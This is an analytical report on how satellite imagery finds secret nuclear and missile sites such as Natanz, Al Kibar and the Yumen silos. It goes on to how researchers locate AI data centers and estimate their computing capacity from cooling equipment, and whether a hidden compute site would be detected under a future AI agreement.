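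Pressure on Iran has not restored inspectors' access. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

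Iran has continued to build at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site about a mile south of Natanz. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote that images alone could not easily determine the site's full purpose. One possibility is the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran originally planned there. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) combines six years of radar and optical data with detailed pictures from July and August 2026. The analysts found more road activity than in any earlier year and inferred that the builders had probably moved from digging to work inside the mountain.

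Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said that satellite images are not enough to determine what is happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that IAEA inspectors should visit to verify its purpose. CSIS pointed out that his government was keeping those inspectors out.

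## Whether satellites find secret sites without a lead

Published accounts do not settle whether US analysts first noticed Natanz in an image or looked there because of a tip. The record is clearer for some other secret sites. Analysts have discovered large, unusual-looking structures in open country from satellite images, but have needed outside help with plain buildings and tunnels.

### The size of the search

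Photographing all of Iran once in 2002 would have taken about 6,000 QuickBird scenes, each covering about 270 square kilometers. The exile group's road directions narrowed the search to one or two scenes. For comparison, the table also shows the sizes of two places in other countries, measured in QuickBird scenes.

| Area to search | Square kilometers | QuickBird scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All of Iran | 1,650,000 | 6,000 |
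| Syria's Deir ez-Zor province, where the secret Al Kibar reactor stood | 33,000 | 120 |
| The missile silo field near Yumen, China | 1,800 | 7 |
| Natanz, if the exiles' directions were right to within 10 km | 400 | 1–2 |

If an analyst can look over one scene in an hour, searching all of Iran would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Searching the area the exiles described would take an hour or two.

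A larger search also produces more false alarms. Reservoirs, factories and army depots all start with excavation, and governments have misjudged suspicious digging before, as at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. If one scene in ten contained an excavation as puzzling as Natanz, a search of the whole country would turn up about 600 false candidates, while a search along the Kashan–Natanz road would most likely turn up only the enrichment site.

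A satellite search would also have had little time, because earth already covered both main halls at Natanz eleven months after QuickBird reached orbit. To photograph all of Iran in that time, the satellite would have had to take about 18 cloud-free scenes every day. Even then, a picture of the site taken before the digging began would have shown only desert.

### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

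In June 2021 two American researchers reported that China was building about 120 missile silos, underground tubes for storing and launching missiles, in the desert near Yumen. Decker Eveleth had found them in commercial satellite images. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains how he recognized them.

The two men already knew a good deal about what to look for. They had been cataloging China's missile forces, and the US Defense Department had reported since 2018 that China seemed to be considering silos for its DF-41 missile. At Jilantai, a missile training area, silo parts had been visible outside the large temporary shelters covering the construction. But they describe no lead that pointed to Yumen.

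They used images from Planet, a company whose Dove satellites photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of 3 meters. The images showed more than a hundred shelters of the same kind, each about 3 kilometers from the next. So many shelters at regular intervals in empty desert had few innocent explanations, though a single one could have been a warehouse. Some images also showed a round pit that a shelter later covered. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, linked each probable launch control center to ten silos.

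Sharper images would have been less useful for this search. According to Lewis and Eveleth, a high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, enough to show about five of the silos at Yumen. Covering the whole field would have taken at least 24 such images, and an analyst would first have needed a reason to order them.

Construction had begun in March 2020, 15 months before the announcement. Lewis and Eveleth first said it started after February 2021, because they had overlooked work visible in older images. But most of the building happened after that date, so a search in 2020 might have found only a few shelters and no obvious pattern.

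Other analysts announced two more finds within about six weeks of the Yumen report. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the Federation of American Scientists announced another 110 silos near Hami on 26 July, and a US Air Force research institute publicized a probable third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August. Images in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* show that the shelters at Hami looked identical to those at Yumen and Jilantai. The quick succession of finds suggests that searches go much faster once analysts know the signature.

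Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* examines bedrock depth, slope, land cover and distance to railways at the three fields, so that analysts can search similar ground elsewhere first. But three fields are a small sample, and China could choose different ground next time.

The Yumen find is good evidence that satellites can discover a site, but Lewis and Eveleth call silos "extremely easy to identify with satellites." China may also have wanted rivals to see them. Lewis leans toward the view that China is building more silos than missiles and may move the missiles around, so that an attacker would have to strike every silo. That plan works only if the attacker knows about the silos. Lewis and Eveleth also don't say how much of China they searched before reaching Yumen, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their find.

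Even at Yumen, images of closed silos cannot show how many of the 120 hold missiles. In the late 1970s the United States planned to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, or 23 shelters for each missile. At that ratio, the silos at Yumen would hold only about five missiles.

### A Soviet radar in Siberia

American reconnaissance satellites made a comparable discovery in mid-1983, when they photographed a huge radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. No earlier tip about it has become public. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland and faced across Siberia.

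A radar of this type cannot work underground because its antenna needs a clear view of the sky. The antenna forms one face of a very large building, and American analysts already knew what other Soviet radars of the kind looked like. The US government could also afford to photograph the Soviet Union repeatedly, which no private group could have done at the time.

The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space and did not admit until 1989 that it violated the treaty. Satellites had shown what kind of machine it was, but the two governments argued about its purpose for six years.

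### The reactor at Al Kibar

Satellite images were much less useful in finding the nuclear reactor that Syria secretly built at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. US officials explained in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) how they had learned of it.

The first clues came in 2001, when US agencies began receiving information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably about nuclear work, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts then searched images of the region and noticed a large, unidentified building in a remote area near the river.

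The search had found the right building, but the analysts couldn't tell what it was for. They saw no large electricity supply, heavy ventilation or cooling system, any of which might have suggested a reactor. They checked older images, but the only sharp ones were taken after the building's exterior was complete.

In the spring of 2007, US agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken at ground level, some of them inside the building. The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel under construction. The openings in its top for fuel and control rods were arranged similarly to those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. To make sure the photographs and satellite images showed the same building, analysts matched its doors, windows and other openings.

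The photographs also showed why the satellite images had helped so little. The building once had a recognizable reactor outline, much like Yongbyon's, but Syria hid it behind thin outer walls and a light false roof before anyone took a good picture from above. The site also lay in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

The images became more useful once analysts knew what they were looking at. The images and photographs together showed pipes carrying river water to an underground tank beside the building, and a separate pipeline returning hot water to the river. The site had no turbines or fuel storage for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes for irrigation. By early August 2007 the pump house and pipeline looked finished, and the officials concluded that the reactor could start without further visible construction.

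US analysts had looked at the building at Al Kibar, in Syria, without knowing what it was. Still, when Syria's president, Bashar Assad, denied that it was a reactor, he asked whether anyone would build one in open desert, "under the watch of satellites" (Associated Press, 2008). Iran's foreign minister had made much the same argument about Natanz in 2003.

The officials at the briefing would not say where the photographs came from, and they had political reasons to publicize the case, including pressing North Korea to admit its role. But they had little reason to invent the order of events, because that order shows how little they had learned from their satellites. They also qualified their conclusions. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had not found the other facilities such a program would need.

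Inspectors have since confirmed the main claim. Excavation at the site uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA judged consistent with a nuclear reactor, according to the Associated Press's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Syria had leveled and buried the remains in 2007, and inspectors got full access only after Assad fell.

At the 2008 briefing, a reporter asked where Syria would have got its uranium, and the officials had nothing they could share. In July 2026 the new Syrian government told the IAEA about another undeclared site, where inspectors found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods. Uranium is so dense that this much would fill only about 4 cubic meters as a solid block, so it could fit in almost any storeroom. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel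 and the United States had been closely monitoring a suspected storage site, apparently the same one, for two years. The article does not identify what first drew their attention to it.

### The tunnels beside Natanz

The tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain are only 2 kilometers from the Natanz enrichment plant, which analysts were already watching, so finding them did not require a search of the whole country. Iran also gave analysts a lead in 2020, when the head of its nuclear program, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced that work had begun on an underground centrifuge assembly plant near Natanz. The announcement followed suspected Israeli sabotage of a workshop above ground.

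Six years of images have not confirmed that the site is an assembly plant. CSIS also considers it possible that Iran is preparing to enrich uranium there or to move in weapons-related work, such as turning uranium into metal. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran took centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the fall of 2025. The CSIS analysts could neither support nor refute this. They doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing and they saw no vehicles or equipment for anything else.

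That is a reasonable inference about a working plant but weak evidence about storage, because centrifuge parts could arrive in the same trucks as cement. The study's sharpest images came from two days in July and August 2026, long after the alleged move, and the analysts wrote that they would need to study daily activity to learn more.

The depth of the tunnels is also uncertain. Some outsiders estimate 80 to 100 meters, based on the amount of rock removed. But CSIS points out that a level or rising tunnel produces as much rock as a descending one, so the heaps outside show only how much Iran has dug.

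A smaller tunnel complex in the same mountain dates from 2007, and Iran has never explained it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, it looked dormant for more than a decade before Iran slowly reactivated it. Albright and Burkhard (2025) wrote in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* that the IAEA had visited neither complex and that Iran was building a security perimeter around both. The Institute suspects that Iran moved enriched uranium into the older tunnels during the June 2025 war, partly because workers later hardened and buried the entrances. Iran might also have hardened and buried them to protect any valuable equipment inside from bombs.

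The IAEA has not been able to learn much more from a distance. In September 2026, Grossi said that images showed movement around Pickaxe Mountain but that the agency had no "concrete information as to activities that may be taking place there," according to Ynet.

### What has changed since 2002

Frequent images are far easier to get now than in 2002, when a customer who wanted a new QuickBird picture might wait months for an image of a single day. At Yumen, analysts could go back through Planet's near-daily images to date the construction. Each main hall at Natanz measured about 160 by 170 meters, or more than 50 pixels on a side at Planet's resolution, so one of Planet's Dove satellites would have recorded the open pit clearly, probably many times.

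Radar satellites can also take images at night and in any weather, because they send out their own pulses and record how strongly the ground reflects them. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark in a radar image, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright.

Software can compare a long series of such images and mark the places that have changed. CSIS used this method at Pickaxe Mountain and distinguished three phases: heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and a surge after that. In the third phase, the radar signal from the roads grew stronger while ordinary images showed less bare soil, which suggested traffic and hard surfaces rather than new digging. The analysts then bought sharper images, which showed fresh concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances.

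Analysts could use the same method to look for new construction across a whole country, but they would also find every new road, mine and housing estate. Change detection can greatly reduce the effort of the initial search, but someone still has to work out what each change means.

Radar does not show what is inside a building either. In July 2021 the satellite company Capella Space took a radar image of one of the shelters at Yumen. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the image clearly showed the frame of the shelter's airlock and some activity where the silo was likely to be, but little else.

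Governments still pay for human sources. According to Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026), the United States in November 2026 offered up to $20 million, and perhaps help relocating, for information about Iranian nuclear sites, equipment or staff. The United States has some of the best reconnaissance satellites in the world, so the offer suggests that it can't learn some important things from them, possibly including the location of the Isfahan enrichment plant.

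### Four conditions for discovery

A satellite can discover a secret site only if the site has a distinctive signature, its construction is visible from above for a while, the search area is small enough for the available images and analysts, and someone looks in time. The table compares the five cases.

| Site | Signature from above | Construction in the open | Area searched | First known clue |
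|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen silos | Identical shelters 3 km apart | Yes, until each shelter went up | Not published | Images |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Giant antenna | Yes | The Soviet Union | Images |
| Al Kibar reactor | Outline like Yongbyon's, later hidden | Yes, but no sharp image of it | One region of Syria | Intelligence about people |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Tunnel entrances and heaps of rock | Only outside the tunnels | Surroundings of a known plant | Iran's announcement |
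| Natanz | Large pit, later buried | Yes, for a limited time | One or two scenes | The exiles' tip, for the public |

A site's owner has the most control over what satellites can recognize. Syria hid a reactor's outline with light walls and a false roof, which probably cost little compared with the reactor. A missile force cannot hide a hundred silos so easily, and the Soviet radar needed an open view of the sky. A centrifuge plant is easier to disguise than any of these because it works just as well inside a plain building.

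Tunneling gives outsiders less time to see anything useful. At Natanz, satellites could photograph the full shape of the halls until builders covered them. At Fordow, Iran's other buried enrichment plant, the halls were inside a mountain, as they are at Pickaxe. At these two sites, satellites can photograph the entrances and the removed rock, but not the shape of the rooms.

The physical needs of a facility can limit where analysts have to look. A plutonium reactor produces a lot of heat and needs water for cooling, so an analyst searching Syria could have started along the Euphrates. Tearline's suggestions for finding missile silos also use physical needs to narrow the search. Centrifuges use so little power that they don't need to be near a river or a large power station, so analysts looking for them would still have to search most of a country.

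Whether analysts look at a secret site in time depends partly on luck and partly on what they expect to find. A satellite can photograph such a site without anyone publicly noticing it, as happened with Arak in 2001. Software that flags new construction could reduce such failures if someone who can recognize the kind of facility examines the results.

A good lead can make up for a weak signature and a large search area, as it did at Natanz, but not for a lack of satellite images from the construction phase. Analysts could see the Al Kibar reactor under construction only because someone had photographed it from the ground at the time.

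## How AI data centers are located and measured from above today

The closest present-day parallel to the Institute's work on Natanz is a public map of large AI data centers made by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Epoch AI buys commercial satellite images of the sites, combines them with other sources and estimates how much computing each site can do. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the map in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later the map covered 99 sites, and Epoch AI put the combined power capacity of their computing equipment at 15.7 gigawatts.

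A large data center is much easier to recognize from above than a centrifuge plant. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the operator must release outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Modern centrifuges would need about 1.4 megawatts to reach the capacity the Institute estimated for Natanz.

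### Where the entries come from

Epoch AI's analysts find candidate sites mainly through leads, in a stage that its *Methodology* calls "discovery." The leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, outside databases and the group's own earlier list of chip clusters. For example, Abilene was already on that list, and The New York Times alerted the analysts to Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

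In the Mississippi case, the analysts had read in a news report that Amazon's data centers were in Madison County, but they still had to search about 1,900 square kilometers, nearly five times the area left to search after the exiles' directions to Natanz. They looked over the county on Google Earth and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, with buildings that resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The images gave them the exact location.

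Two other entries came closer to starting with an image. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of a Meta data center, the analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. However, they were searching there because of a lead about Meta, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft was hiding its site.

Epoch AI gives these cases as examples, so they cannot show what share of the 99 entries began with an image. None of these cases began with a search of a whole country. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study edited and published by the Federation of American Scientists, a trained image analyst doubts that such a search would work even for the largest sites, because their buildings may look too generic. The analyst describes automated detection as still mostly an idea, partly because software would have trouble telling data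 centers from other industrial buildings.

### Cooling equipment as a signature

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building and usually looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators form rows of plain rectangles along the walls. A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, tends to look like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

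Some visible features of data centers vary by country. Chinese operators often put a building over the substation, and FAS notes that some operators in the United Arab Emirates do the same because of the heat. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Cooling is the most useful of the three because the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use. But a standard Amazon data center, which can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and expects it to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

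Chinese builders are also trying other designs. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts whose cooling system has no central chillers. The heat still has to leave the buildings, but an analyst who counted only chillers could badly underestimate such a site.

### From fans to megawatts to chips

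Analysts first identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, while a cooling tower has a few large ones and cools water by letting some of it evaporate. To count the fans, they need images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, about twice as sharp as QuickBird's. Epoch AI then estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

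The next step converts cooling capacity into IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. If the analysts don't know how many chips a site has, they estimate the number from the IT power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

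The factor of 1.74 covers the other equipment the chips need, including processors, memory and networking. Finally, the analysts express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance.

The table shows these steps for one of the eight buildings at Abilene. The analysts had six estimates of the building's total power, some from direct reports and others from their cooling and chip models.

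| Step | One building at Abilene |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in the image | Rows of chillers with 24 fans each |
| Total power, six estimates | 139–190 megawatts |
| Total power, value chosen | 147 megawatts |
| IT power | 103 megawatts |
| Nvidia GB200 chips, at about 1,200 watts each | About 50,000 |
| Computing capacity, at slightly over 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip | About 127,000 H100-equivalents |

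Eight such buildings at Abilene have 824 megawatts of IT power, or 103 megawatts each, and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Crusoe, the campus's developer, had already reported the same power per building. In September 2026 an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six finished buildings had 618 megawatts, also 103 each. Because the companies have given these figures themselves, Abilene is useful for checking the method but doesn't show well what analysts could learn from images alone.

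### How far off the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI warns that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate. In an earlier version of the warning, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI attributed this range to fan speed, which cannot be measured from a still image.

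In practice the errors have been smaller. Where the analysts had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had used the same reference data to adjust the model. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimated 103 megawatts for a building like those at Abilene, that range would be 74 to 144 megawatts.

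An accurate estimate of a data center's cooling capacity can still be far from the power its chips use, as Google's site in Omaha shows. At one building, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit that lists the towers' water flow implies about 212 megawatts. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each finished building at only 79 megawatts. Google may have installed spare towers or planned for hotter chips.

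Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. When the analysts treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. They recognized that this was unrealistic for the building's size, but they might have missed a smaller error.

The best outside check comes from SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. By 22 August 2025, the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, with an estimated capacity of roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX later disclosed in a financial filing that its first cluster at the site had approximately 110,000 of these chips and 210 megawatts of computing power. Epoch AI found that its own cooling estimate from an October image also fit the filing.

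This agreement is less independent than it looks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had posted about the chips before the filing, and 404 Media quotes an Epoch AI note that cites those posts to support the 110,000 figure. Analysts who know the expected answer may choose assumptions that lead to it.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

When Epoch AI launched the map, its 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers worldwide had received. The group rounded the map's share to 15 percent. The other 85 percent or so was missing, most of it because Epoch AI had not yet studied it. The figure can easily be misread as the share of AI computing that is hidden, though 404 Media reported it correctly under a headline about "hidden datacenters."

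Coverage has since tripled. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives the July figure, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September figure.

| Date | Sites on the map | Estimated share of deployed AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Early December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the share of the world's AI computing covered by its map has a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch calculates the share by comparing the sites on the map with its estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. Satellite images can't supply that total, because a count based on them would leave out any data centers that nobody has found.

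Many of the data centers missing from the analysts' data are probably ordinary. The analysts generally leave out sites that opened before 2024 and give priority to the largest ones, although many sites under 100 megawatts could together provide a lot of computing power. They also know less about countries where local governments don't publish permits. In the United States, a permit application for backup diesel generators can reveal their number and capacity, the site's owner and the building plans.

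China's data center capacity is harder to measure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own data, so it has a commercial reason to stress how unreliable other figures are. It has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, including both ordinary and AI facilities.

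### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia relied much more on images than its work at Abilene did. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone had far fewer cooling towers, and the equipment had not changed for at least six months. Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably did not contain powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate.

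That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment. The group used the cooling model to estimate their IT power at 286 megawatts, then multiplied this by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district, to get about 217 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, three of the four buildings are running, with a combined 170 megawatts.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips are in use four months after they are sold. They estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The Institute had a similar problem at Natanz, where it could measure the halls but needed other sources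 for the output of each centrifuge.

The occupancy figure is uncertain because Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than others in the district. As a rough check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have used 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which they considered plausible.

They also concluded that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. At the time, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Later in November, it raised that estimate to 1,475,000, which reduces Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Even the top of Horinger's range would be less than a tenth of the new figure.

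Huawei did not hide the campus. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and in September 2026 a local government announced that one of the buildings had completed an acceptance procedure. The analysts therefore knew the location, the owner and some dates before they started counting fans.

### What images show during construction

Satellite images are most useful while a data center is under construction, according to an FAS study. Analysts can follow the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and the arrival of cooling equipment. An image taken before the roof goes on may also show how the builders plan to arrange the server racks. The study's author had helped label images for Epoch AI's map, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

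One of the study's two cases is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at the site, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. An analyst could not have told from the image what Khazna was going to build. After the announcement, images from October confirmed that work had begun.

The images were also good enough to check Khazna's later statements. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The company had first promised to open the site by September 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

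In January 2026, Musk said that the Colossus 2 data center had reached 1 gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling capacity.

Aerial and satellite images have also helped enforce a permit. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, an older data center in Memphis. FAS reports that its owner had permission for 15. After residents complained, the company began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The people who checked only had to count the turbines, because they already knew the site's address and the permitted number.

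### Whether a site is running

A finished building may not have its chips yet. At Abilene, the last four buildings had roofs and looked structurally complete in late July 2026, but Epoch AI did not count two of them as operational until Oracle said in September that it had delivered them. The 1 November opening date for the other two is an estimate based on how long an earlier building took.

At Horinger the analysts found more direct signs. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. These signs show that the cooling system was on when the satellite passed, but not how hard the chips were working.

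Analysts disagree about how much they can infer from parked cars. Epoch AI took the small number of cars beside two buildings at Abilene as a sign that the buildings were not yet fully operational. FAS argues that vehicles by themselves show little more than the presence of staff. Cars are more useful as supporting evidence alongside other signs, such as the removal of cranes and construction equipment.

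Thermal images, which record heat instead of reflected sunlight, could help with this problem. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), the British satellite company SatVu claims that its images, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which substation units and cooling equipment are under load. The article is marketing aimed at investors, and SatVu published it more than two months before launching its second satellite on 30 March 2026.

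FAS thinks images this sharp would probably show useful heat patterns at data centers, but it leaves testing this to future research. The idea is physically sound because a running data center gives off a lot of heat. However, a 3.5-meter pixel is too coarse to separate the fans on a chiller, so analysts would still need ordinary images to count them.

SatVu's example is a bitcoin mine in Texas. Bitcoin-mining computers also turn large amounts of electricity into heat, so a thermal image could show that a site was running, but not whether its computers were training an AI model or mining bitcoin.

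### Who uses the chips

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who uses it. Epoch AI points out that AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. For Google's site in Omaha, the map lists the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user but marks the entry "speculative."

A site can also change users without any visible change, because the chips and cooling equipment can stay where they are. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, signed an agreement with SpaceX to use all of the site's computing capacity. Analysts learned of the change from the agreement.

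The purpose of the work is just as hard to see, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users. Huawei's documents suggest that the servers at Horinger are suitable for both, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different customers. To learn what any of them are doing there, an outsider would need information from the operator, the customers or someone with access to the machines.

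## Whether a deliberately hidden computing site would be found

Epoch AI's map covers data centers whose owners announced them, applied for permits or at least did not try to hide them. A state that meant to cheat on an agreement to limit its AI training would try to hide the data centers it used. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have drafted several. Inspectors would need a way to find undeclared data centers, and the evidence on whether they could comes mostly from known sites and from calculations.

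### Why a large site is hard to hide

Optimists about detection point first to heat. A buried centrifuge hall can run on an ordinary factory's electricity supply, but a computing site as large as one building at Abilene needs enough power for a small city and has to release nearly all of it outdoors as heat.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. It also proposes monitoring electricity use and searching customs records for key components, and notes that the IAEA already uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations and plan inspections.

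When the IAEA checks a declaration, it starts from a place the state has named, so its practice supports a narrower claim than the optimists make. SatVu's (2025) heat image of a Texas bitcoin mine has the same limitation, because the company knew where to point the satellite.

### Why smaller sites look ordinary

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that a search for buildings would be reliable. Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few data centers, but they are learning to divide the work among distant sites (distributed training). If this works well enough, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart don't know how far distributed training will advance, but they think a state breaking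 an agreement would accept a 30 percent cost increase.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how a data center's outward signature weakens as the site gets smaller. It compares three sizes and assumes about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
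| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling equipment that is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An analyst who saw an array of towers beside a small building would have a reason to examine the site more closely.

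A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the kind of cooling a hospital might have. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no external feature that would distinguish it from an ordinary business.

The change is less consistent than these three sizes suggest. SpaceX uses air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, which is far larger than any of them, so analysts can't count on seeing cooling towers at every big site.

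Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw nearly the same power day and night, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A small hidden site would also be one of millions of business customers with similar bills. Outsiders would need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

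Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show only the outside of a building, and the aircraft need access to the airspace above it. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't help with a broad search.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Their detection figures come from sites that nobody tried to hide, and enough chips are missing from the public record to fill a site in that range. They acknowledge that they have not studied concealment closely and that intelligence agencies may see more than open research suggests.

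Al Kibar is a good reason for their caution. Syria disguised the reactor there with thin walls and a false roof, which kept American analysts from recognizing it even after they had spotted the building.

### A limit in megawatts

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a power limit of about 10 megawatts, and the computing a megawatt supports varies widely. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at Abilene, but 2.7 at Huawei's campus at Horinger. Ten megawatts would therefore support some 12,000 H100-equivalents with Nvidia's chips and fewer than 4,000 with Huawei's. A state that depended on its own, less efficient chips would need more power for the same computing, which would make it easier to catch.

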